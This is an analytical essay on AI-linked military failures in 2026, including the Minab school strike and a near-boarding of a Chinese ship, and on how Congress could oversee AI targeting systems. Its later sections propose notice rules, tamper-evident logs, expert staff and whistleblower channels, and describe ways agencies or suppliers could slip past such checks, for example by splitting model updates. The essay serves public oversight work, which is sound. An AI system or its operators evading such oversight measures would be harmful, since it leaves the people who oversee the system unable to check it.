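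## Will the AI failures of 2026 bring reform?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one of the causes. Two days before Bloomberg's report, CNN revealed that American forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of AI. Congress has sometimes made rules after revelations like these and sometimes done nothing.

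### The school in Minab

The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The school building had belonged to the base until the authorities fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), staff began phoning parents to collect their children after bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Many children were still at the school when the missiles hit some time after 11.

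Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, and Iranian officials have given figures above 175. In April the county prosecutor lowered the count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total at no more than 168.

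The counts differ partly because the explosions left many bodies that doctors could identify only by DNA, and because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. The figure of 168 also became a political symbol. Iran's footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup, two months after the prosecutor lowered the count. The prosecutor's figure nearly matches the number of names Airwars has found, although Airwars used his list as one of its sources.

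There is much less doubt about who fired. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a "targeting error" six days later. Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had fired, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

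### What AI had to do with it

Most of the reported mistakes could have happened without AI. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared targets never learned of it. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Briefly's summary of an article arguing that the blame was misplaced, says a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian protection office. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cuts stopped it from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not hit.

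Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was also a cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises them as saying that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The headline overstates this, since the officials described AI as one of several contributing causes. The public still doesn't know whether Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike looked at before doing so.

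The two explanations are compatible. An old database entry is more dangerous when software can turn it into a target before anyone has time to check it. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the war's first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

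If that is what happened in Minab, requiring someone to check the age of the intelligence might have saved the school. A more accurate model might not have, because it would have worked from the same outdated information. Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* treats a deliberate attack on the school as a real possibility, noting that the strike spared a newly opened clinic in the same complex. But patchy records would explain equally well why the school was hit and the clinic was not, and none of the reported findings points to intent.

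### The Chinese ship

The second case is simpler, but the evidence for it is thinner. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

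CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, says an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest and got a wrong answer. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo. Both accounts could be true if the analyst trusted the chatbot's wrong answer. The claim that a chatbot almost started a war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place.

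As far as anyone can tell, AI played a more direct part here than in Minab, but nobody was hurt, which makes the case easy for Congress to miss. The notice rules for lethal strikes and cyber operations apply to operations that are carried out, so the Pentagon probably had no duty under them to report one that it called off.

### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked questions. In March, forty-six Democratic senators asked whether software or a person had caused the Minab strike, according to *The AI Target Room and the Minab School Massacre*, on the blog Leading So People Will Follow. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, testified that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active missile base. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to release its findings, brief Congress and present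 a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also put off a related review of the intelligence. By October, officials said the main inquiry had been nearly complete for months. DeCamp, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the public would not see the report before the elections on 3 November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

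A few Republicans have joined in. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on both the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, partly for ignoring laws meant to protect civilians. Truthdig reported that senators from both parties were trying to use the defence bill to freeze three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the Minab inquiry and other investigations of civilian harm. Lawmakers had tried the same tactic over the boat strikes, and it had only partly worked.

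So far only one of these requests has clearly covered both cases. In late October Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November. They cited the school and the ship, but their main subject was the president's use of chatbots. They referred to reports that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

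Congress moved much faster in 1975. The Senate set up Frank Church's committee 36 days after Seymour Hersh's article on CIA spying. Nine months have passed since Reuters reported that American forces had probably hit the school, and Congress has created no comparable inquiry. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Hersh's article appeared just before a new Congress met, and Democrats had enlarged their majorities in the November 1974 elections. The equivalent moment is January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers.

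### A surveillance scandal or a drone strike?

That change is the best reason to expect reform. Democratic chairs, including Garcia, will be able to subpoena the Minab report instead of writing letters about it. They will also have draft rules to start from, since both chambers' versions of the 2027 defence act cover AI that helps choose targets. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) contains questions for legislators to ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

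The war could help or hinder reform. It is still going on, and legislators are reluctant to restrict forces in combat. But it is unpopular, and O'Connor reported that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to the Republicans' defeat in November. The unpopular war in Vietnam made Congress more willing to challenge the CIA in the 1970s.

Even so, Minab looks more like the drone strikes than the surveillance scandals. The dead were foreigners in a country at war with the United States. Oversight falls mainly to the armed services committees, which have traditionally deferred to the military. The strike became public within hours, so the argument is about its causes. The CIA's 2002 strike in Yemen also became public quickly, within days. Hersh and Snowden, by contrast, revealed programmes that collected information on Americans, and members of Congress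 could imagine their own constituents among the targets.

Uncertainty about the cause also makes it easier for legislators to do little. Those who oppose new rules can blame the old database, and those who want to protect Hegseth can blame the software. But critics of the war could also use AI as a reason to investigate unrelated staffing cuts.

The ship does not closely resemble either kind of case, because it had no victims. But it put Americans at risk, and Raskin and Garcia wrote that it could easily have led to war with China. That gives members whose voters care little about Iran a reason to take an interest.

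Trump could still veto bills from a Democratic Congress, which would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. New rules are therefore most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which he has his own reasons to sign. The drone and cyber rules passed that way, and both mainly required the Pentagon to send notices.

### The dates the record gives

The wait could start in March 2026, when Reuters reported that American forces had probably hit the school, or in September, when Bloomberg and CNN reported AI's role in the two cases. Adding the earlier disclosure lags to each month gives these dates.

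| Lag from the record | Months | From March 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First covert action law | 3 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Cyber operations | 7 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| Median of the nine cases | 17 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Median with four failed scandals added | 31 | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| Court control of wiretaps | 46 | January 2030 | July 2030 |
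| Armed drones | 133 | April 2037 | October 2037 |

If Trump signs a 2027 defence act this month with the AI provisions intact, the lag will be nine months counted from March, or three counted from September. Three months would match the fastest response in the record, but that figure would be misleading because senators had drafted their provisions by June, before either of the September stories. Those stories could at most have helped to keep the provisions in the bill.

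The deployment lag is already long. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the strike, which killed two farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and blew off a third man's arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the results.

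Maven's part in that raid became public only in 2026. Counting from the raid, the military has used AI to help find targets for at least 86 months without a law that specifically requires it to tell Congress when it does. Congress took less time than that to pass such a law for cyber operations, but more time for drones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These dates are based on the assumption that Congress will treat AI roughly as it treated earlier secret technologies. But frontier AI differs from them in several ways, including who makes it.

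Private companies build the models and sell them to the government. The NSA's telegram programme also relied on private companies, but AI companies have customers, rivals and lawsuits outside the government, and these have already revealed military uses. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made the contract terms public, and a lawsuit against xAI produced the sworn statement about Grok's use in the war. More disclosures of this kind would shorten the lag.

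But a supplier may know little about how its product is used after the sale. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Congress could subpoena a company and learn what it had sold, but not how soldiers had used it.

General-purpose models make rules harder to write. A statute can easily name a drone that fires a missile, but the chatbot that analysed the ship's manifest could also have summarised a budget or drafted a letter. A duty to report every use would produce more reports than the committees could read. Legislators and their voters use chatbots themselves, whereas they had no such experience with intercepted cables, and most people now know that a chatbot can give a confident wrong answer. That familiarity may help the subject attract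 attention faster, but agreeing on which uses to regulate will probably take longer.

Because models are updated often, the Pentagon can easily answer any scandal by saying it has already replaced the model. Updates also make investigation harder. Unless somebody has kept the old version and a record of its outputs, an inquiry a year later may be unable to find out why the model made a mistake. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI results they rely on in making decisions, but Wilkinson notes that it leaves them to judge when a use is important enough. An agency could easily decide not to keep a chatbot's answer to an analyst's quick question.

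AI may also reduce the number of people who know that something has gone wrong, because fewer people see each decision when software does more of the work. Interception and drone strikes needed analysts who could object, refuse or talk to a reporter. Leaks have continued so far. Officials told Bloomberg about the Minab review, and CNN found four sources for a boarding that never took place. But the effect should grow as agencies automate more, and it would lengthen the period of secrecy before any disclosure lag begins.

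In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, describes how AI makes secret programs even harder to oversee. Secrecy is one black box, because it hides what an agency does from the public and most of Congress. AI adds another inside it, because even the people operating a system may be unable to explain its output. A committee with full access to an agency's secrets would still face that problem. Congressional aides reviewing CIA drone strikes could at least ask why an analyst thought a man was a militant, whereas the operator of a targeting model may know only that the model flagged him.

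The 2019 attack in Syria shows the combined effect of the two boxes. The survivor knew that helicopters had hit him, and NPR found enough evidence to make the Pentagon reexamine the attack. Yet the public did not know for more than six years that AI had picked out the vehicle. Fire alarm oversight depends on people who can see the harm, and here those people could not see that AI had helped cause it.

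The differences will probably bring a first, modest rule sooner, because lawsuits, company disputes and everyday experience keep AI in the news. But they will probably delay a rule that lets Congress check how the military uses AI. Legislators would have to agree on which uses the rule covers, make the Pentagon keep the records, and hire people who can interpret them.

### Forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements based on the earlier cases and the politics of the next Congress.

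| Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A committee holds a public hearing mainly on AI in military targeting, with a Pentagon witness, by June 2027 | 85% | No such hearing by 30 June 2027 |
| The Pentagon or Congress publishes an official account of the Minab inquiry, even a censored one, by December 2027 | 65% | No account by 31 December 2027 |
| A new law puts a specific duty on the Pentagon over AI that proposes or confirms targets, by January 2028 | 75% | No such law by 31 January 2028 |
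| No law by January 2028 gives committees automatic access to these systems' records, or notice before their first use | 85% | The president signs such a law by 31 January 2028 |
| Neither chamber creates a permanent committee for military AI by December 2028 | 95% | Either chamber votes to create one by 31 December 2028 |

The hearing is the safest of the positive predictions because the new majority can hold it without anyone's permission. Publication of the Minab findings is less certain. The election that gave the Pentagon a reason to wait is over, but the president has publicly denied what the report is said to conclude, and a fight over a subpoena could last beyond 2027.

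A duty on targeting AI could pass in either of the next two defence acts. Both chambers have approved or drafted something similar, and the main risk is that negotiators reduce it to another study. Automatic access to records would be a much larger concession. The Senate's strictest draft didn't include it, and Congress never obtained it for the military's drone strikes.

Proof that an agency had used AI to watch Americans illegally would make a strong law much more likely, since the surveillance reforms of 1978 and 2015 both followed similar revelations. A serious attack on the United States would make one less likely. If Congress passed a law granting a right to inspect records by January 2028 without any new domestic scandal, the comparison with drones would have been too pessimistic.

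Even a response that took the median 17 months from September 2026 would arrive in February 2028, which may be too late. In November 2026 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

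The group had just shortened its forecasts sharply, and it could lengthen them again. Armed forces may also take years to make good use of a new capability. But the mismatch would remain even if the earliest dates proved wrong, because models change so often that the systems in use when a law passes will differ from the ones that prompted it.

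## How should oversight of frontier AI be designed?

Congress has usually made rules for a secret technology after agencies were used to running it without them, and most of those rules only require officials to give notice. AI models change too fast for this approach to work well. Congress needs rules it can write once and apply to each new model. The hardest choice is whether agencies should need its permission before using one.

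### Permission before use

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive should have to obtain a law before it uses AI for the functions it could most easily abuse. The scheme has five steps:

1. Congress lists the "Protected Use Cases." Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
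2. It bans AI from those uses by default, with standing exceptions for testing and for some lower-risk systems, such as "narrow" AI. Officials and suppliers who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties.
3. Agencies build and test prototypes with money from Congress, and brief the committees as they go.
4. The president submits a detailed proposal, which covers the models inside the system, the test results, the safeguards, who may operate it and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
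5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill to approve that one system. The ban still applies to all others.

O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants may refuse an unlawful order because they have consciences and fear prosecution, but a government could build an AI system that always obeys. If one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. O'Keefe also thinks Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for every possible one.

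The German Bundestag approved armed drones in advance, but Congress has rarely been able to do the same. It normally needs enough votes to stop a covert action or a weapon, and often enough to override a veto. Under O'Keefe's scheme, the system would stay off unless Congress approved it, so the president would need the votes instead. Because approval would require an ordinary law, the scheme would not conflict with the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against vetoes by Congress alone.

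But Congress often does nothing for reasons unrelated to the merits. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock could cripple the government's ability to use AI, but replies that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be disastrous. He adds that Congress already decides major defence purchases individually. It does, but AI systems, unlike warships, can go out of date in a few months. A guaranteed vote within a fixed number of days, which Congress has often promised for trade agreements, would answer the objection about gridlock better.

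The scheme would also need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority, so Congress could probably protect only a short list of uses. O'Keefe's examples are all domestic and so don't include choosing targets abroad, though he says the list is incomplete. An agency could also argue that a model that only ranks targets is "narrow."

### Notice, and who receives it

For uses outside the ban, Congress could require an agency to notify the committees thirty days before it first uses AI for a sensitive job, and again before any major change to the system. In an emergency, the agency could start at once and notify them within 48 hours. In every notice, the agency would have to name the supplier, describe the job, give the test results and state who can switch the system off.

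Congress already imposes a thirty-day wait on new special access programmes. This is short, but it gives members time to ask questions before the agency depends on the system.

The full committees should receive the notice, along with at least one technically trained aide from each party. In a handwritten letter in 2003, Senator Rockefeller said he felt unable to fully evaluate a complicated programme because he could not consult staff or counsel. A president can confine a covert action finding to the Gang of Eight for 180 days, and a model updated monthly could go through six versions in that time.

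Officials will say that wider notice means more leaks, and they have real examples, such as the leak of the CIA director's testimony on Angola in 1975. But a notice that an agency plans to use a model doesn't reveal where or when the agency will attack, so the argument for secrecy before a raid mostly doesn't apply. Test results are more sensitive, because an enemy could exploit a known weakness, but members could read those in a secure room.

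### The job, whichever agency does it

The oversight duties should depend on what a system does. They would apply to any system that proposes or ranks targets, chooses whom to put under surveillance or carries out cyber attacks, whether its operator works for the Pentagon, the CIA or a contractor. Otherwise a change of agency can reduce scrutiny, as it did when drone strikes moved from the CIA to the military.

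Committees could also organise their own staff by function. A Just Security article on AI and intelligence oversight recommends that aides specialise in a function across all the agencies, because nobody can understand everything a single agency does.

General-purpose models make it hard to define what oversight should cover. The same chatbot can summarise a budget and a list of suspects, and officials can describe the second task as office work. The House's draft defence bill has a useful test, which is whether the AI is meant to "materially influence" a decision to use force. Agency lawyers would still be the first to decide what that means, but Congress could check their decisions by requiring a full inventory that includes the systems an agency thinks are exempt. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes something close to this, with a senior official in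 each agency who must tell an outside overseer about every existing or planned national security AI system.

### Records that staff can inspect

To let committees check a notice, agencies should keep each version of a model and log the data it received, what it recommended, and how long the operator took to agree. Cleared aides should be able to pick cases at random from these logs and have access to the incident repository proposed in the Senate's draft.

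Overseers should pick at random which records they inspect, because the congressional aides who reviewed drone strikes depended on what the CIA chose to show them. Reading documents on an agency's computers is also risky, because CIA staff searched the Senate Intelligence Committee's files on such computers during its study of the agency's interrogation program.

The agency could, with little effort, partly protect the log against tampering by sending the committee a hash each day, a short code that a computer calculates from the log. If anyone altered the log later, its hash would no longer match the one the committee held. The committee would not hold any secrets, but it still couldn't detect an event that nobody had logged.

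A complete record of targeting decisions would be valuable to foreign spies, so the logs should stay in the agency's buildings and the aides should read them there. Officers who expect politicians to read their decisions may hesitate or find ways to keep things off the record, and this problem is harder to solve. American aviation regulators reduce a similar problem by sparing pilots most penalties for honest mistakes they report within ten days. Congress could offer officers similar protection, but not for reckless or deliberate acts.

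### Experts who work for Congress

Few congressional aides could interpret such a log, but Congress used to employ people for this kind of work. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, after members complained that the executive's experts had them "outmanned and outgunned." Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 studies and other papers over two decades. The office had at most 143 employees in its last decade, plus contractors, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million a year.

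The office was able to resist the Pentagon. In 1984 it declined a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the paper was politically biased and disclosed highly sensitive information. Three outside reviewers chosen by the office's director commended the paper, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

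Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting government, and it closed on 29 September. Representative Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee responsible for its budget, praised its "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies did the same work. Critics also said its studies could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. The Federation of American Scientists blames the closure on too few members of Congress ever using the office. These explanations are compatible, because an office that works slowly, and mostly for committee chairs, will have few defenders when Congress wants to cut spending.

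Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. But the act forbids the office to operate laboratories or test facilities, so Congress would probably have to amend the act before the office could test a model itself.

In October 2026 five House members, including the California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to create a successor to Congress's former technology office. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The bill specifies no funding, and similar bills have failed. The office's staff might include scientists on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, but getting a security clearance could take much of that year.

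O'Keefe wants a permanent Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff and secure computers, where members could try out a prototype. Most of its experts would work for either the majority or the minority, and a smaller nonpartisan group would serve both. This might increase demand for the office's advice, since members are more likely to consult people they trust. It could also produce two rival sets of facts, as happened when members of both parties watched the same boat strike video. The nonpartisan group should therefore run the tests and leave the party staff to argue about what the results mean.

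Congress's auditor, the GAO, opened a technology office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Expanding it further would be quicker than creating a new office, and would avoid the duplication Packard complained about. But the director of national intelligence writes the rules for the GAO's access to the intelligence agencies, so Congress would also have to give the analysts a right of access.

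### What should expire

Permission to use a system should expire, but the duty to report on it should not. Congress has done the reverse with special access programmes, which can continue even though the annual reports on them have ended.

An expiry date also has to stop the activity it covers, which Section 702's did not. O'Keefe would use expiry dates for particularly risky systems, and would let Congress make an approval lapse if the agency breaks the conditions attached to it. That lapse could happen without another vote, but somebody outside the agency would have to decide whether the conditions had been broken.

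A useful system could shut down in the middle of a war because members of Congress are arguing about something else. A single extension of perhaps 60 days, limited to operations already under way, would reduce that risk. The law should make further extensions difficult, or Congress will keep postponing the deadline.

### One committee or several

In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI asked the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead on AI in national security, with hearings and "robust oversight" of autonomous weapons policy (The Washington Times, 2024). Intelligence agencies, however, answer mainly to the two intelligence committees and the two appropriations subcommittees for defence. A system that both finds and attacks targets could concern all of these bodies.

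Several committees are safer than a single joint committee. A joint committee would learn more and be harder for agencies to play off against other committees, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had those advantages and still became a champion of the programme it oversaw. The committees should receive the same notice and share one technical staff, so that agencies don't have to explain everything to each one separately.

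When committees share responsibility, each may wait for another to act. Congress could name a lead committee for each use of AI, such as Armed Services for targeting and Intelligence for surveillance. Other committees could still hold hearings, as the Senate Judiciary Committee did on warrantless surveillance.

### Outside boards, inspectors and whistleblowers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest existing model for an outside overseer of secret AI. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended it (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025) and made it independent in 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They can read classified files across the government, except those on covert action, to check how counterterrorism programmes affect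 people's rights.

*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* credits the board with explaining to the public how the phone records programme and Section 702 worked, and whether they were effective. But at the end of 2023 the board had only 25 staff, just one of whom it identified as a technologist. The chair was its only full-time member, and it often had too few members to operate. In its existence it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

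In January 2025 President Trump fired the board's three Democrats, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. That May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, saying that such power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended the ruling, reasoning that the members report only to the president.

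The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. In mid-November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with the board. Even a victory couldn't return Felten to his seat, because under the original order, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), he could serve only until 29 January 2026.

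A new AI board inside the executive branch would probably have the same weakness, however long its members' terms. Congress could instead put the board in the legislative branch, like the GAO, whose head the president cannot fire. The board could then inspect AI systems and publish reports, but it could not order an agency to stop using a system. That is a real loss, although the privacy board could only recommend changes too.

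Inspectors general have far more staff than the privacy board. The one at the Department of Homeland Security had a budget of $214.9 million when the board had $12.3 million. They work inside agencies, know where to look, and can start a review without waiting for Congress to ask. But presidents can remove them too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law requires. Congress could at least require inspectors to send their findings on AI to the committees and the agency's head on the same day.

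Whistleblowers can reveal things that neither inspectors nor aides thought to look for. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" can go to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after government lawyers decided that it didn't concern an intelligence activity. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them about it.

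For AI, the law should let people take concerns directly to cleared committee staff, and it should clearly cover engineers at the supplier. Some angry employees might use the channel to disclose secrets, as agencies worry, but telling a cleared aide is safer than telling a reporter.

### One model, twelve updates a year

A fictional example shows how these rules would work. A private company supplies a classified model, Sextant, to a military command fighting abroad. Each day Sextant ranks 1,000 possible targets, and officers consider the top 100. The company delivers a new version on the first of every month.

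Version 7 arrives on 1 July and gives more weight to how many phones gather in a building. When the company runs it on a fixed set of old cases, 18 of the top 100 targets differ from version 6's list, and two of the new ones are clinics. The command starts using version 7 that day. On 9 July an officer approves a strike on a clinic that Sextant ranked 41st.

The table considers each rule alone.

| Rule | What Congress would learn | Who would learn it, and when | Where the rule could fail |
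|---|---|---|---|
| Notice law as it stands | Nothing | Nobody | The strike hits a building in an existing war, and doesn't target a specific person |
| Prior approval | Sextant's design, test results and permitted changes | Both chambers, before version 1 enters service | The approval permits routine retraining, so version 7 needs no vote |
| Thirty-day notice of major changes | 18 of the top 100 targets have changed | The full committees, on 1 July | The company calls the update maintenance |
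| Duty tied to the job | The same facts, even if the CIA takes over Sextant | The same committees, by the same deadline | Lawyers describe Sextant as a filing tool |
| Kept records | The clinic's rank, and that the officer took 20 seconds to approve it | Cleared aides, when they sample July's log | The log doesn't explain the rank, or nobody samples that case |
| Technical staff | Version 7 ranks clinics higher than version 6 did | The committees, about two weeks after they ask | The company won't share the model |
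| Expiry date | A year's errors and near misses | Both chambers, before they vote on renewal in December | Members postpone the date without reading the record |
| Several committees | What the lead committee missed | A second committee, at its own hearing | Each assumes that another is handling it |
| Whistleblower channel | An engineer's warning about clinics | The intelligence committees, by 10 August if she reports it on 20 July | Lawyers decide that targeting isn't an intelligence activity |

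Only the thirty-day rule would have kept version 7 out of service on 9 July. If the law had defined a major change as one that replaces more than ten of the top 100 targets, the command could not have used version 7 until 31 July, and technical staff would have had a month to find the clinics. The committees still couldn't have vetoed version 7, but if staff had found the clinics, the command would have known about the fault before deciding whether to go ahead.

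The company could avoid the rule by splitting the change in two, with nine new targets in July and nine in August. The law should therefore compare each version with the last one Congress heard about, not with the previous month's. A more serious failure would occur if the set of old cases included no clinics. The test would then show nothing alarming, and the first evidence of a problem would be a strike on a clinic.

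The wait would also keep the command about a month behind if every update were a major change, even when the enemy had altered its tactics or the new version fixed a dangerous error. The emergency exception would have to cover these cases, and the committees would need to watch how often the command used it.

### The case for giving Congress less control

Many people who want the government to adopt AI quickly think Congress already interferes too much. The Just Security article on intelligence oversight makes their case well. Committees check whether a project meets its budget and schedule, which works for a satellite or a building. AI development is iterative and requires some failure, so overseers who demand fixed milestones will discourage useful experiments. Asking for ever more detail also doesn't help members judge whether a programme is going in the right direction.

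On this view, Congress should act like a company's board, which questions strategy and risk and leaves daily decisions to managers. The article proposes closed briefings twice a year on the most important AI projects, plus informal talks that the committees agree not to use later to reprimand the agencies. It argues that the agencies will be more candid if they trust their overseers, and that China won't wait for them.

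The briefings are a good idea, but they rely on officials telling the truth. Without a record, an official like William Casey could mislead the committees and nobody could hold him to what he said. Records would let the committees leave daily detail to the agencies without taking their word for everything.

None of these rules would make a commander ask permission in the middle of a battle, where the need for speed is a good argument against it. Approval and notice come before a system enters service, and keeping a log barely slows anyone down. Speed also makes checks beforehand more valuable. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

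Gridlock is the best argument against prior approval. Section 702 lapsed largely because of disputes that had little to do with surveillance. Under a default ban on AI, legislators could withhold approval to gain leverage in similar disputes, and the system they blocked might be one that prevents attacks or spares civilians. That is a strong reason to keep the list of protected uses short, but notice and inspection don't require a vote each time.

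The sceptics also have a point that some legislators lack expertise. The House task force acknowledged that members and their aides have "varying levels of understanding of AI." Representative Sean Casten, a sponsor of the bill for a new technology office, says he can evaluate energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity (Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)). But leaving AI to the executive doesn't guarantee expert review either, since the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was badly short of staff in early 2026.
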